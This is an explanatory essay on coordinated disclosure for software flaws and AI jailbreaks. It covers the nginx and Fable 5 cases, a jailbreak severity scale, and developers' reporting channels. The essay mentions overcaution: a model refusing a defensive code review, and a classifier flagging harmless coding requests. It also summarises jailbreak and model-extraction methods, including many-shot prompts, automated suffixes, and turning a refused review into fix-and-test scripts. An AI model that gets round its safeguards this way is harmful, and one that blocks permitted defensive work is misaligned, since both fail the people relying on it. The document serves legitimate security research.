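# Coordinated disclosure, embargoes and how fast the hazard of disclosure falls

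## Why finders delay publication

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a security flaw first privately tells those who can fix it, then publishes the details once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. Security researchers developed the practice for ordinary software. People who study AI models now face much the same choice when they find a way past a model's safeguards, or evidence that a model can do something dangerous. They have to decide whom to tell, how long to wait and what to publish.

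In October 2026 the security company Xint was in that position with nginx, a web server program that handles traffic for roughly a third of all websites, according to Otto (2026), in *It's NGINX's turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches*. Xint had found five flaws, the worst of which let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to the company's account, *Disclosing an Internet Breaker* (Leano, 2026), two researchers found one flaw with their own AI tools. A colleague then ran Xint's automated product on 50,000 lines of nginx code, with no human guidance, and it found four more within 90 minutes. A language model wrote demonstration code for each of the four in under ten minutes. Over the next few days the team built full attacks, and adding a separate Linux flaw let them take over the whole machine.

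Leano dates the discovery to October 11. Xint reported the flaws on October 16 through HackerOne, a platform that receives and checks such reports, and the report reached the nginx developers at F5, the company behind the software, on October 27. The patch came out on November 18, Pacific time. Xint published nothing about these critical flaws for more than five weeks, even though nginx is among the most widely used software on the internet.

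Otto reports that a group led by Wiz Research independently found two of the same flaws as Xint. Xint's chief executive told Otto that nobody else testing nginx with AI had found the critical bug. Six days later, Leano wrote that several researchers had reported the critical bug after Xint did, and that someone may have reported another of the five flaws before Xint did. A finder can easily be wrong about who else knows of a flaw, and every day of waiting gives other people time to find it as well as giving the developers time to fix it.

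### Terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with four partner agencies. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the weakness. A proof of concept demonstrates that the flaw is real, but it may need much more work before it is useful in an attack. A patch changes the software to remove the flaw, but it protects only the machines on which someone installs it.

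The vendor is the company or project that supplies the product. The maintainers look after its code and, in open-source projects, are often volunteers. A coordinator is a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors and helps vendors that share a flaw release their fixes together. An embargo is an agreement among everyone who knows about a flaw to keep it secret until a set date or event.

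With AI models, the usual finding is a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, single out universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide variety of harmful requests. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can usually block a jailbreak for all users at once, but only if it reads the report. Barton-Cooper sent xAI a report in October 2025 and got only an automatic reply. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters, so the developer can't recall or update the copies.

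### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told only the vendor. The case for secrecy is that an attacker who has never heard of a flaw cannot use it, and the vendor can repair it privately. *Full Disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) described how this worked after the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 and became a clearinghouse for reports. CERT/CC checked each report, alerted the vendors and published the details once there was a fix.

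Under that last condition, vendors lost nothing by putting off a fix, because nothing would be published until they had one. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish, or ran smear campaigns against those who did, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

Full disclosure grew out of frustration with vendors that did not act on private reports. Its supporters published everything they knew on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued that publicity made vendors act, and that people who favored secrecy wrongly assumed the researcher was always the first to find a flaw, when attackers had sometimes shared it for months or years. They also defended publishing the technical detail, because vendors tended to dismiss vague reports as theoretical and nobody outside the company could check a patch without demonstration code. Schneier concluded in 2001 that about eight years of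 full disclosure had helped much more than it had hurt. He based this on changes in vendors' habits, which are reasonable evidence about vendors but don't measure the damage disclosure caused.

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, wrote *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) when Code Red, Nimda and three other computer worms had just done billions of dollars of damage. He pointed out that all five used flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and that some even reused the published file names and code. Culp argued that administrators did not need such instructions to protect their systems, just as people do not need to know how to cause a headache to treat one with aspirin. He wanted researchers to work with the vendor until the patch was ready, and then to publish which products were affected, how to protect them and what an attacker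 could do, but not how to carry out the attack.

The copied code is strong evidence that detailed exploits help attackers, but much weaker evidence that finders should wait for a patch before publishing. By Culp's own account, vendors had released the patches long before the worms appeared, sometimes a year before. The worms spread through machines that nobody had updated, so a rule against publishing before the patch would not have stopped them.

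Large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier answered that there really was a fire. But Schneier also wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice and then publish as promised. He thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools, and he opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, such as air traffic control. By then CERT/CC had stopped waiting indefinitely and allowed vendors 45 days, while Microsoft was proposing 30 days of secrecy. Both camps accepted a private warning, but they still disagreed about how much to publish afterwards and whether the vendor or the finder should decide when the wait was over.

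Vendors called their preferred version "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) summed up the usual practice: the researcher notifies the vendor privately, the vendor fixes the flaw "at some later date", and the full details come out then or afterwards. Google wanted a hard limit of 60 days. In the same week, Microsoft proposed dropping the word "responsible" and began using "coordinated" instead, as Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* reported. Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, still disagreed with full disclosure but invited its supporters to get in touch.

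The change of name left vendors in control of when flaws were published. Google took that control away in July 2014, when *Announcing Project Zero* (Evans, 2014) introduced a full-time team to look for flaws in software across the internet, including other companies' products. Project Zero gave every vendor the same 90-day deadline, after which it would publish whether or not a patch existed. Google's researchers had let vendors choose the date for over a decade, and many fixes had taken more than six months while some never came (Project Zero, 2019). The team called that older approach "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The term has since widened, and CISA and its partners now advise vendors to include time frames for both the fix and the disclosure in their published policies.

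Some researchers still practice immediate full disclosure. In June 2026 an anonymous researcher released exploits for at least 15 products without telling the vendors, and attackers were soon using at least two of the flaws, according to SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026). Poireault (2026), in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, put the number of exploits at more than 30. Some were of little consequence. Developers had fixes ready by the end of the month for two serious flaws, in libssh2 and Gitea, so the pressure that full disclosure relies on may well have worked, but the release left users open to attack in the meantime.

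### What a delay is for

One reason finders delay publication is to give developers time to make a fix. In the nginx case, the reports took 11 days to reach the developers, who needed another 14 to produce a patch that Xint could test. The release came 8 days later. Other companies may also need some of that time. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) described a security firm using the hours before an announcement to add protections to its product and write notices to its customers. Space Rogue was angry at a company that had published early, but he also admitted that vendors drag their feet.

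Delaying publication until a set date also limits how long a vendor can do nothing. Adam Shostack argued in *"Faux" Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006) that the threat of disclosure is what moves vendors, which he thought Schneier had missed in crediting full disclosure with forcing them to act. A threat works only while the finder still has something to withhold, so a researcher who publishes on the first day loses that leverage before the vendor can respond, and one who promises to wait as long as it takes never has any.

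A fixed deadline gives vendors time to fix a flaw while maintaining the threat of publication. Project Zero reports that, by July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws it sent them within the deadline, and one vendor was responding 40% faster than it had seven years earlier. These figures are encouraging, but they have no comparison group, and vendors may have been getting faster for other reasons. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports at the expense of those without deadlines, so part of the gain may come from the order in which vendors handled reports.

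The two purposes conflict. A vendor with a difficult repair needs a long delay and a vendor that is stalling should get a short one, but the finder may not be able to tell from outside which one it is dealing with. CISA and its partners warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw on their own. They also warn that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

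### Disclosure hazard

How long a finder should wait depends on how much harm publishing would do, and this is easy to confuse with how dangerous the flaw is. Anyone can burn down a house with petrol and a match. That is a very dangerous fact, and printing it in a newspaper would make no difference to the number of fires, because every arsonist already knows it. The disclosure hazard of a finding is the extra harm to expect from publishing now, compared with not publishing, given what attackers already know and can do. For a finding at time t:

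H(t) = (expected harm if the finder publishes at t) − (expected harm if the finder does not)

The disclosure hazard is the extra damage that publishing a flaw would cause, so damage that would happen either way doesn't count. In a made-up example, attackers are already using a well-known flaw, and will do $90 million of damage if the finder keeps quiet and $95 million if the finder publishes. Nobody else has noticed a second, obscure flaw, which will lead to $1 million of damage if the finder keeps quiet and $30 million if the finder publishes. The well-known flaw is much more dangerous, but its disclosure hazard is $5 million, compared with $29 million for the obscure one.

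In RCPmag's *Those Pesky Whistle Blowers* (2002), a satirical column from the dispute over Culp's essay, a bank manager blames a man who said in a newspaper interview that the vault was unlocked, because dozens of people came to open it the next day. The column mocks the manager, who should have locked the vault. But those dozens of visitors are the disclosure hazard, since they would not have come without the interview. If the whole town had already been trying the door for weeks, the interview would have brought hardly anyone new, even though the vault held just as much money. If thieves had been stealing from the vault every night without the depositors' knowledge, the interview would have let the depositors take their money out. The hazard would then be negative, because the harm would come from staying silent.

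Schneier's related idea, the "window of exposure", is the whole area under a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. In his graph, the danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, climbs steeply when someone writes an exploit, and falls after the patch without ever reaching zero. Disclosure hazard is only the area that publication would add.

Project Zero argues that publishing the few flaws vendors fail to fix in time has a roughly neutral effect on what attackers can do in the short term. Its reports typically describe one link in a chain of flaws, and the team reasons that an attacker with the skill to build the rest of the chain could usually have found another way in without the report. This argument holds only while turning a report into an attack remains difficult, and AI is changing how difficult that is. Xint's proofs of concept took minutes to produce, though its experts still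 needed a few days to turn them into full exploits. If less skilled attackers can soon do the same from a published report, publishing will become more hazardous.

Easier discovery has the opposite effect, because other people can find the same flaw sooner and a finder's silence then protects users for less time. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reposts an abstract in which Melissa Hathaway argues that AI models can now find exploitable flaws on their own at unprecedented speed and scale. Which effect is larger will vary from one finding to the next, so a finder cannot simply copy the delay that suited the software of 2014. The finder has to estimate how fast the disclosure hazard falls after discovery, then choose a delay it can justify given that rate and the harm that continues in the meantime.

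## Sorting the finding: who can fix it, and what publication would add

Before choosing a delay, a finder has to work out what it could achieve. That depends first on who can fix the problem, because if nobody can, there is no patch to wait for and the finder needs some other reason to stay silent. If someone can, it also depends on whether the fix reaches everyone at once or each user has to install it, and whether anyone can recall the affected product during the repair. Finally, the finder has to assess the disclosure hazard, which comes from what an attacker would learn from publication that they don't already know.

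### Five kinds of finding

| Finding | Who can fix it? | Does the fix reach everyone at once? | Can anyone recall the product? | Can a delay lead to a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in someone's software | The vendor or maintainers | No, users must install it | Rarely | Yes |
| A jailbreak of a hosted model | The developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the reported technique |
| A weakness of an open-weight model | The developer, but only in later models | No | No | Not for copies people already have |
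| An attack that works on many developers' models | Each developer separately | No | Only the hosted models | For some of the models |
| A capability finding | Nobody, by patching | There is no fix to send out | Only if the model is hosted | No, but defenders can prepare |

With ordinary software, a delay usually does lead to a fix, but the vendor can't make people install it. Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, is an extreme case. It was in Log4j, a component that a great many programs use for logging. According to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*, a patch came out shortly after the discovery, but the US Department of Homeland Security estimates that finding and fixing every vulnerable copy will take at least a decade.

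The developer of a hosted model can block a jailbreak for every user in one step, and can withdraw the model if the block takes too long. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines, which is one reason it doesn't run a disclosure program for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree that fixes must take that long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Either way, a fix covers only the reported technique and perhaps its close relatives. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every adversarial prompt. It is therefore reasonable for a finder to wait until the developer has blocked the reported jailbreak, but not until the model has no jailbreaks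 left.

For an open-weight model, the developer can build better safeguards into the next version, and companies that host the current one can add filters. Neither step affects the copies on other people's machines, and the next version may be no better. FAR.AI, the testing nonprofit that Gleave leads, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past the newer model's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time. The case shows that a developer may leave a publicly known weakness unfixed, so a finder who waits for the next version is relying on the developer to act. Because the jailbreak was already public, the case doesn't show how DeepSeek would have treated a private report.

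When an attack works on several developers' models, each developer has to make its own fix, and attackers can move to whichever model is still vulnerable. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), breaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held. With differences that large, delaying publication will probably get a fix from some developers but not others. The finder also has to reach all of them, and the non-disclosure agreements attached to some bug bounties leave it unclear whether a finder may tell a second developer.

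A capability finding is evidence that a model can do something dangerous, such as finding software flaws that other models miss. The developer can restrict that model. In June 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos 5 model only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. But other developers will build similar models after some lag, and no patch can prevent that. The lag is useful because defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything like it. Announcing that a model is good at finding flaws teaches attackers little, far less than they would gain from the model itself.

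A single report can contain several kinds of finding. Someone who uses a jailbreak to make a hosted model find a new flaw in a web server has a software flaw, a jailbreak and possibly a capability finding to report. The web server's maintainers need to know about the flaw but not the jailbreak, so the finder should sort each part separately.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

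Peter Swire, a law professor, set out to explain why two groups of experts gave opposite advice about secrecy. Computer security people said that there is no security through obscurity, while the military said that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that each group was right about its own conditions. His model asks how much publication would help attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders, by teaching them how to fix it and alerting more of them to the problem. Ranking each effect as low or high gives four cases:

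| | Publication helps defenders little | Publication helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Publication helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Publication helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Publication is clearly right in the open source case and clearly wrong in the military case. It hardly matters in the public domain case. Information sharing is the difficult case because the same facts are valuable to both attackers and defenders. Coordinated disclosure is one way to handle it.

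Swire also explained why secrecy tends to fail sooner for computers than for armies. A guard hiding behind a door will surprise the first burglar, but if that burglar can leave unharmed, come back a thousand times and tell his friends, the hiding place is soon worthless. Attackers can likewise test firewalls, mass-market software and encryption repeatedly with little effort or risk. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), had already distinguished first attacks from repeated ones and considered how attackers learn and share what they know.

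Swire argues that the case for publishing is strongest when a product has many outside users, when nobody can warn only the friendly ones, and when no central authority can put the defenses in place. The case is weakest when the defenders can reliably identify one another and have a chain of command.

A software flaw such as the ones Xint found in nginx fits the first description well. Anyone can run nginx, and F5 could write the patch but could not install it on other people's servers, so the public has to know at some point. But the open source camp also assumed that publication gives attackers little help, and some evidence contradicts that. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure was followed by faster and wider attacks and a higher risk of a first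 attack. Finders did not choose between the two routes at random, so the flaws may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that such flaws fit information sharing better, where publication helps both attackers and defenders.

Before a patch is released, a software flaw calls for a private report. After the release, the case for publishing grows stronger, because attackers can study the patch while administrators still need a reason to install it. PentesterLab (2026) observes that AI has made it much easier to turn small pieces of public information into working exploits, so keeping quiet at that stage hides less from attackers than it did in 2004.

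A jailbreak of a hosted model is much closer to the military case. There is one defender, the finder can identify it with certainty, and it can put the fix in place for everybody. Publishing the prompts before the fix would help attackers and do almost nothing for users, who can't repair the model themselves. (It might still pressure a developer that ignores reports.)

But attackers can also query a hosted model repeatedly, which, by Swire's point about repeated attacks, limits how long the secret will last. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by a Washington think tank, describes an automated method that the UK's AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. The method improves an attack using only the model's outputs. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The developer does have an advantage over a software vendor, because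 the attempts pass through its own servers. Anthropic, for example, keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. Swire's model therefore supports secrecy for this kind of finding, but gives no reason to expect secrecy to work for long.

Swire's model can't be used to determine how long a delay is too long, because its inputs are only rankings. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but called the model semi-mathematical for that reason. The rankings can also be hard to assign. Aitel (2004), writing from the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's claim that computer and physical security do not differ in any necessary way. Aitel pointed out that you know whether someone stole your chair today, but you may not know whether someone hacked you. If attackers are already using a flaw and nobody has noticed, a finder may rank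 the help that disclosure gives attackers as high when it is close to nothing.

### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026, people with access to much the same evidence disagreed about what kind of finding they had, and as a result a widely used model went offline for more than two weeks.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the report and on June 12 issued an export control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access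 for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script to test his access every minute, lost it at 9:59 that evening, according to the log he published (Willison 2026).

According to CNAS, officials acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". It was the first time the United States had used these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* replied that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt all new releases across the industry.

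Anthropic shared the researchers' paper with Katie Moussouris, who now runs the company Luta Security, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. Moussouris recounts in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers asked Fable 5 for a security review of open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to fix the code, which it did, and they took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this the find, fix and test work that defenders do every day, and denied that it was a bypass.

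A script that tests a repair has to try to trigger the flaw, so it can look very much like a demonstration of an attack. That may be why Anthropic, Moussouris and the government described the same output so differently. The prompts alone couldn't settle the matter, because it depended on whether the output gave an attacker anything new.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the outputs in the report added little to what attackers already had, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers had used known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find. A harder test would have used code with flaws that only a Mythos-level model could find, to see whether the same request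 unlocked that ability too. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model worse for defense. The 99% figure is evidence against the first prediction. The second held up better, since Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Moussouris later complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" get in defenders' way.

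Anthropic concluded that there was no agreed standard for which jailbreaks developers should treat as urgent or when governments should act. CNAS likewise blamed the lack of an established process. A shared scale would at least have forced each side to say what it thought the jailbreak added, but it might not have been enough on its own, because trust was also low. Axios, as quoted by Willison, cited a source familiar with the administration's thinking who said the solution might come down to an "attitude fix". CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order, and that dozens of security experts had signed a letter against it.

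### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

By early July 2026 Anthropic had published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which grades jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The five bands are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

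Two of the four axes measure what an attacker gets. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes the attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if the output is full of false leads that an expert has to weed out. Breadth is the number of targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

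The other axes measure how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. This is separate from capability gain, which concerns skill in computer security. A jailbreak could require a very experienced prompter and still produce something that would impress a professional hacker. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

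The grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional band, but if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Graders may raise the provisional band but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has produced a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known ones. In examples from *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

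Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that a jailbreak's severity depends on its date, because what attackers can do without the model changes over time. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and gotten it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the attacker would have gained a secret way into an enormous number of systems. The capability gain, and therefore the severity, would have been high. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

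Log4Shell is still dangerous to anyone running an old copy of Log4j, but the jailbreak's capability gain score drops to zero because the jailbreak adds nothing to that danger. Disclosure hazard likewise depends on how much danger publication would add. The Amazon report would probably also have scored at or near zero on capability gain, because many other models could do the same work.

Severity still differs from disclosure hazard in how it treats discoverability. A jailbreak that is already widespread online gets the full score for discoverability, while an equally powerful one that a finder has kept secret scores lower, although publishing the secret one would do far more harm. A finder who wants to use the scale can therefore score the jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if it were public, and compare the scores.

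That difference matters more for jailbreaks that are serious to begin with, because harm grows exponentially from band to band. If, hypothetically, each band is three times as harmful as the last and publication raises a jailbreak by one band, a jailbreak that would have done $1 million of damage does $3 million, an increase of $2 million. One that would have done $9 million does $27 million, an increase of $18 million.

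The scale also leaves out where people are using the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can act on a company's live systems. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10, has a similar problem. Its base scores do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine, and CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on them.

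### Who does the grading

The company that has to fix a jailbreak, and that will look bad if it is serious, often decides how serious it is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers usually grade reports against rubrics that outsiders can't see, and have reason to grade them too low because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. A finding that one developer puts in its top category might barely interest another. Resilient Cyber makes a similar complaint about the CJS scale, comparing it to software vendors scoring their own products.

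The Fable 5 case partly supports this objection. Anthropic judged its own jailbreak to be minor, chose the outside expert who read the paper, and then helped write a scale on which the jailbreak would score very low. That doesn't make its judgment wrong. Its main argument was that weaker models could do the same things. Anyone with the report and access to those models could check this, but hardly anyone outside the companies and the government had the report.

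Publishing the rubric, as Anthropic has done for cyber jailbreaks, deals with part of the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale, but they also want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and they want statistics published on how often developers overrule that expert. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models across the industry. It also proposes its own criteria: how universal the jailbreak is, whether it survives long conversations and autonomous work, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the method. A government grader would have less reason to protect a developer's reputation, though after the events of June some developers may doubt its neutrality.

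*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own jailbreak rating system in November 2026. The system is modeled on CVSS and covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A common system would make it harder for two developers to give the same jailbreak very different grades, but developers would still be grading jailbreaks of their own models. For now, a finder who reports a jailbreak should record how they would score it and why, including which other models they tried, so that the developer's grade is not the only one.

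## Telling the developers before publishing

A finder who knows which organization could fix a problem still has to get a report to the right people there. This is usually simple with ordinary software, because vendors publish an address for reports and a coordinator can step in when nobody answers. AI researchers have adopted the practice of telling developers first, but many AI developers still offer no proper way to report a jailbreak.

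### How AI researchers took up the practice

Before chatbots had a mass audience, the people to warn were often other academics. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke 13 published methods for protecting machine-learning models against deceptive inputs. The researchers followed the security field's rule that affected parties should hear first, and told the developers of all 13 methods before publishing. The developers of 12 confirmed the results. As far as the researchers knew, no working product relied on any of the methods, so the warning was more useful for checking the findings than for protecting anyone.

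By 2023 the affected parties were companies with very widely used products. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Zou and colleagues, introduced an automated way of generating jailbreaks. They told the organizations hosting the closed models before publishing, but did not say how long before. They expected the examples they printed to stop working, and doubted that anyone could fix the underlying weakness. They still published the method in full, because they thought this would do little extra harm for the time being. The method was simple, similar techniques were already in print and many handmade jailbreaks were circulating. The point about handmade jailbreaks is the weakest part of this argument, because a company can block known prompts but an automated method keeps producing new ones.

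Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, made ChatGPT repeat its training data and recovered over ten thousand passages for $200. They discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30 and set a 90-day wait before publishing. In early August, several other researchers came across the same behavior, and at least one posted about it. None of them realized that the model was repeating training data, which limited the damage. Even so, other people could find the flaw during the 50 days between its discovery and the report to OpenAI.

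In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) copied the final layer of commercial models through the ordinary paid interface, which let users see and adjust the probabilities of likely next words. Copying the whole layer of two OpenAI models cost less than $20. In a 2024 post with the same title, they wrote that they had a working attack in November 2023, notified the developers in December and waited 90 days. Google then changed its interface, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. The changes made the attack considerably more expensive but did not rule it out.

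The team also notified popular services that the attack did not affect, in case a variant would work on them. It got OpenAI's permission before copying anything, deleted the data afterwards and decided not to publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models it had measured. Few people who find a flaw are so well placed, since this one lay in a single optional feature that the companies could restrict, and the team included an OpenAI employee and several people from Google DeepMind.

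In 2024 Anthropic was both the finder of a vulnerability and one of the affected vendors. Its researchers described many-shot jailbreaking, which packs a long prompt with example exchanges. The attack also worked on competitors' models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and the researchers alerted others to the problem, according to Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier*. They also tested an extra step that checked and altered prompts before the model read them, which cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic could add such a step to its own products, but it could only tell its competitors about the problem. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a regular process for developers to share risks and remedies, and describes a pilot with other labs.

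### How many papers report it

Disclosure appears much rarer in counts that include less famous papers. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology and found that none clearly declared coordinated disclosure. Many attacked old models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, so there may have been nobody to notify. Papers that attacked newer commercial models didn't mention disclosure either, though some researchers may have notified a company without reporting it. The sample also left out preprints, where many of the attack papers appear, so zero is not a good estimate of how often jailbreak researchers disclose.

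*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Nine of the teams bypassed a model's safeguards to make it cooperate, and none of the nine reported telling the model's provider. The one team that found an ordinary software flaw did report it to the vendor, and three other teams contacted a provider about dangerous abilities they had seen. So these researchers knew how to notify a company, but the ones who bypassed safeguards may have seen the bypass as a tool for their experiment rather than a finding.

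Mainstream computer security is only a rough comparison. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that 257 of 1,154 papers (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Many of the rest had no vulnerability to disclose, so the rate among papers that found one is higher. None of these counts covers jailbreak papers as a group.

Some researchers explain why they chose not to notify developers. *ADVERSA* (2026) measured how models' safeguards wear down over long conversations. Its author notified no vendors because the successful jailbreaks framed requests in ways that were already widely known. But the author also withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers, which suggests that they could have helped the developers too.

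*REPRO* (2026) presents an automated jailbreak generator and gives similar reasons. The harmful requests came from public tests that developers already run, the strategies came from published papers, and the full set of attacks stayed private. But the team released code that other people can use to generate their own attacks. Although the requests and strategies were public, the developers may not have seen anything like the attacks the generator produces. The team calls its decision "an ongoing judgment" and intends to notify vendors when it finds new attack structures.

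Conference rules may push more researchers to notify developers before publishing. Happe and Cito report that six major security conferences now reserve the right to reject papers that violate their ethics rules, and that four of them require or encourage coordinated disclosure in some circumstances. Most of the papers Happe and Cito counted came before these rules. A researcher can still reason, as *ADVERSA* does, that a jailbreak built from known parts isn't a new vulnerability and that the disclosure rule doesn't apply.

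### Where a jailbreak report can go

Researchers who want to notify a developer may not find a channel for doing so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the state of these channels in August 2026. The bounty programs in the table cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Developer | Route for a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CBRN bounty | Accepted applicants only; a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
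| Anthropic | CBRN bounty | Accepted applicants only; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak program for Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no non-disclosure agreement and no payment |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No way to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Safety email address | Outside the company's bounty program |
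| Meta | No concrete route | Jailbreaks are outside the scope of its disclosure program |

The non-disclosure agreements in the two bounty programs have no end date. A finder who signs one can't pressure the developer by setting a deadline for publication, and the developer alone decides whether anyone else learns of the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements now protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

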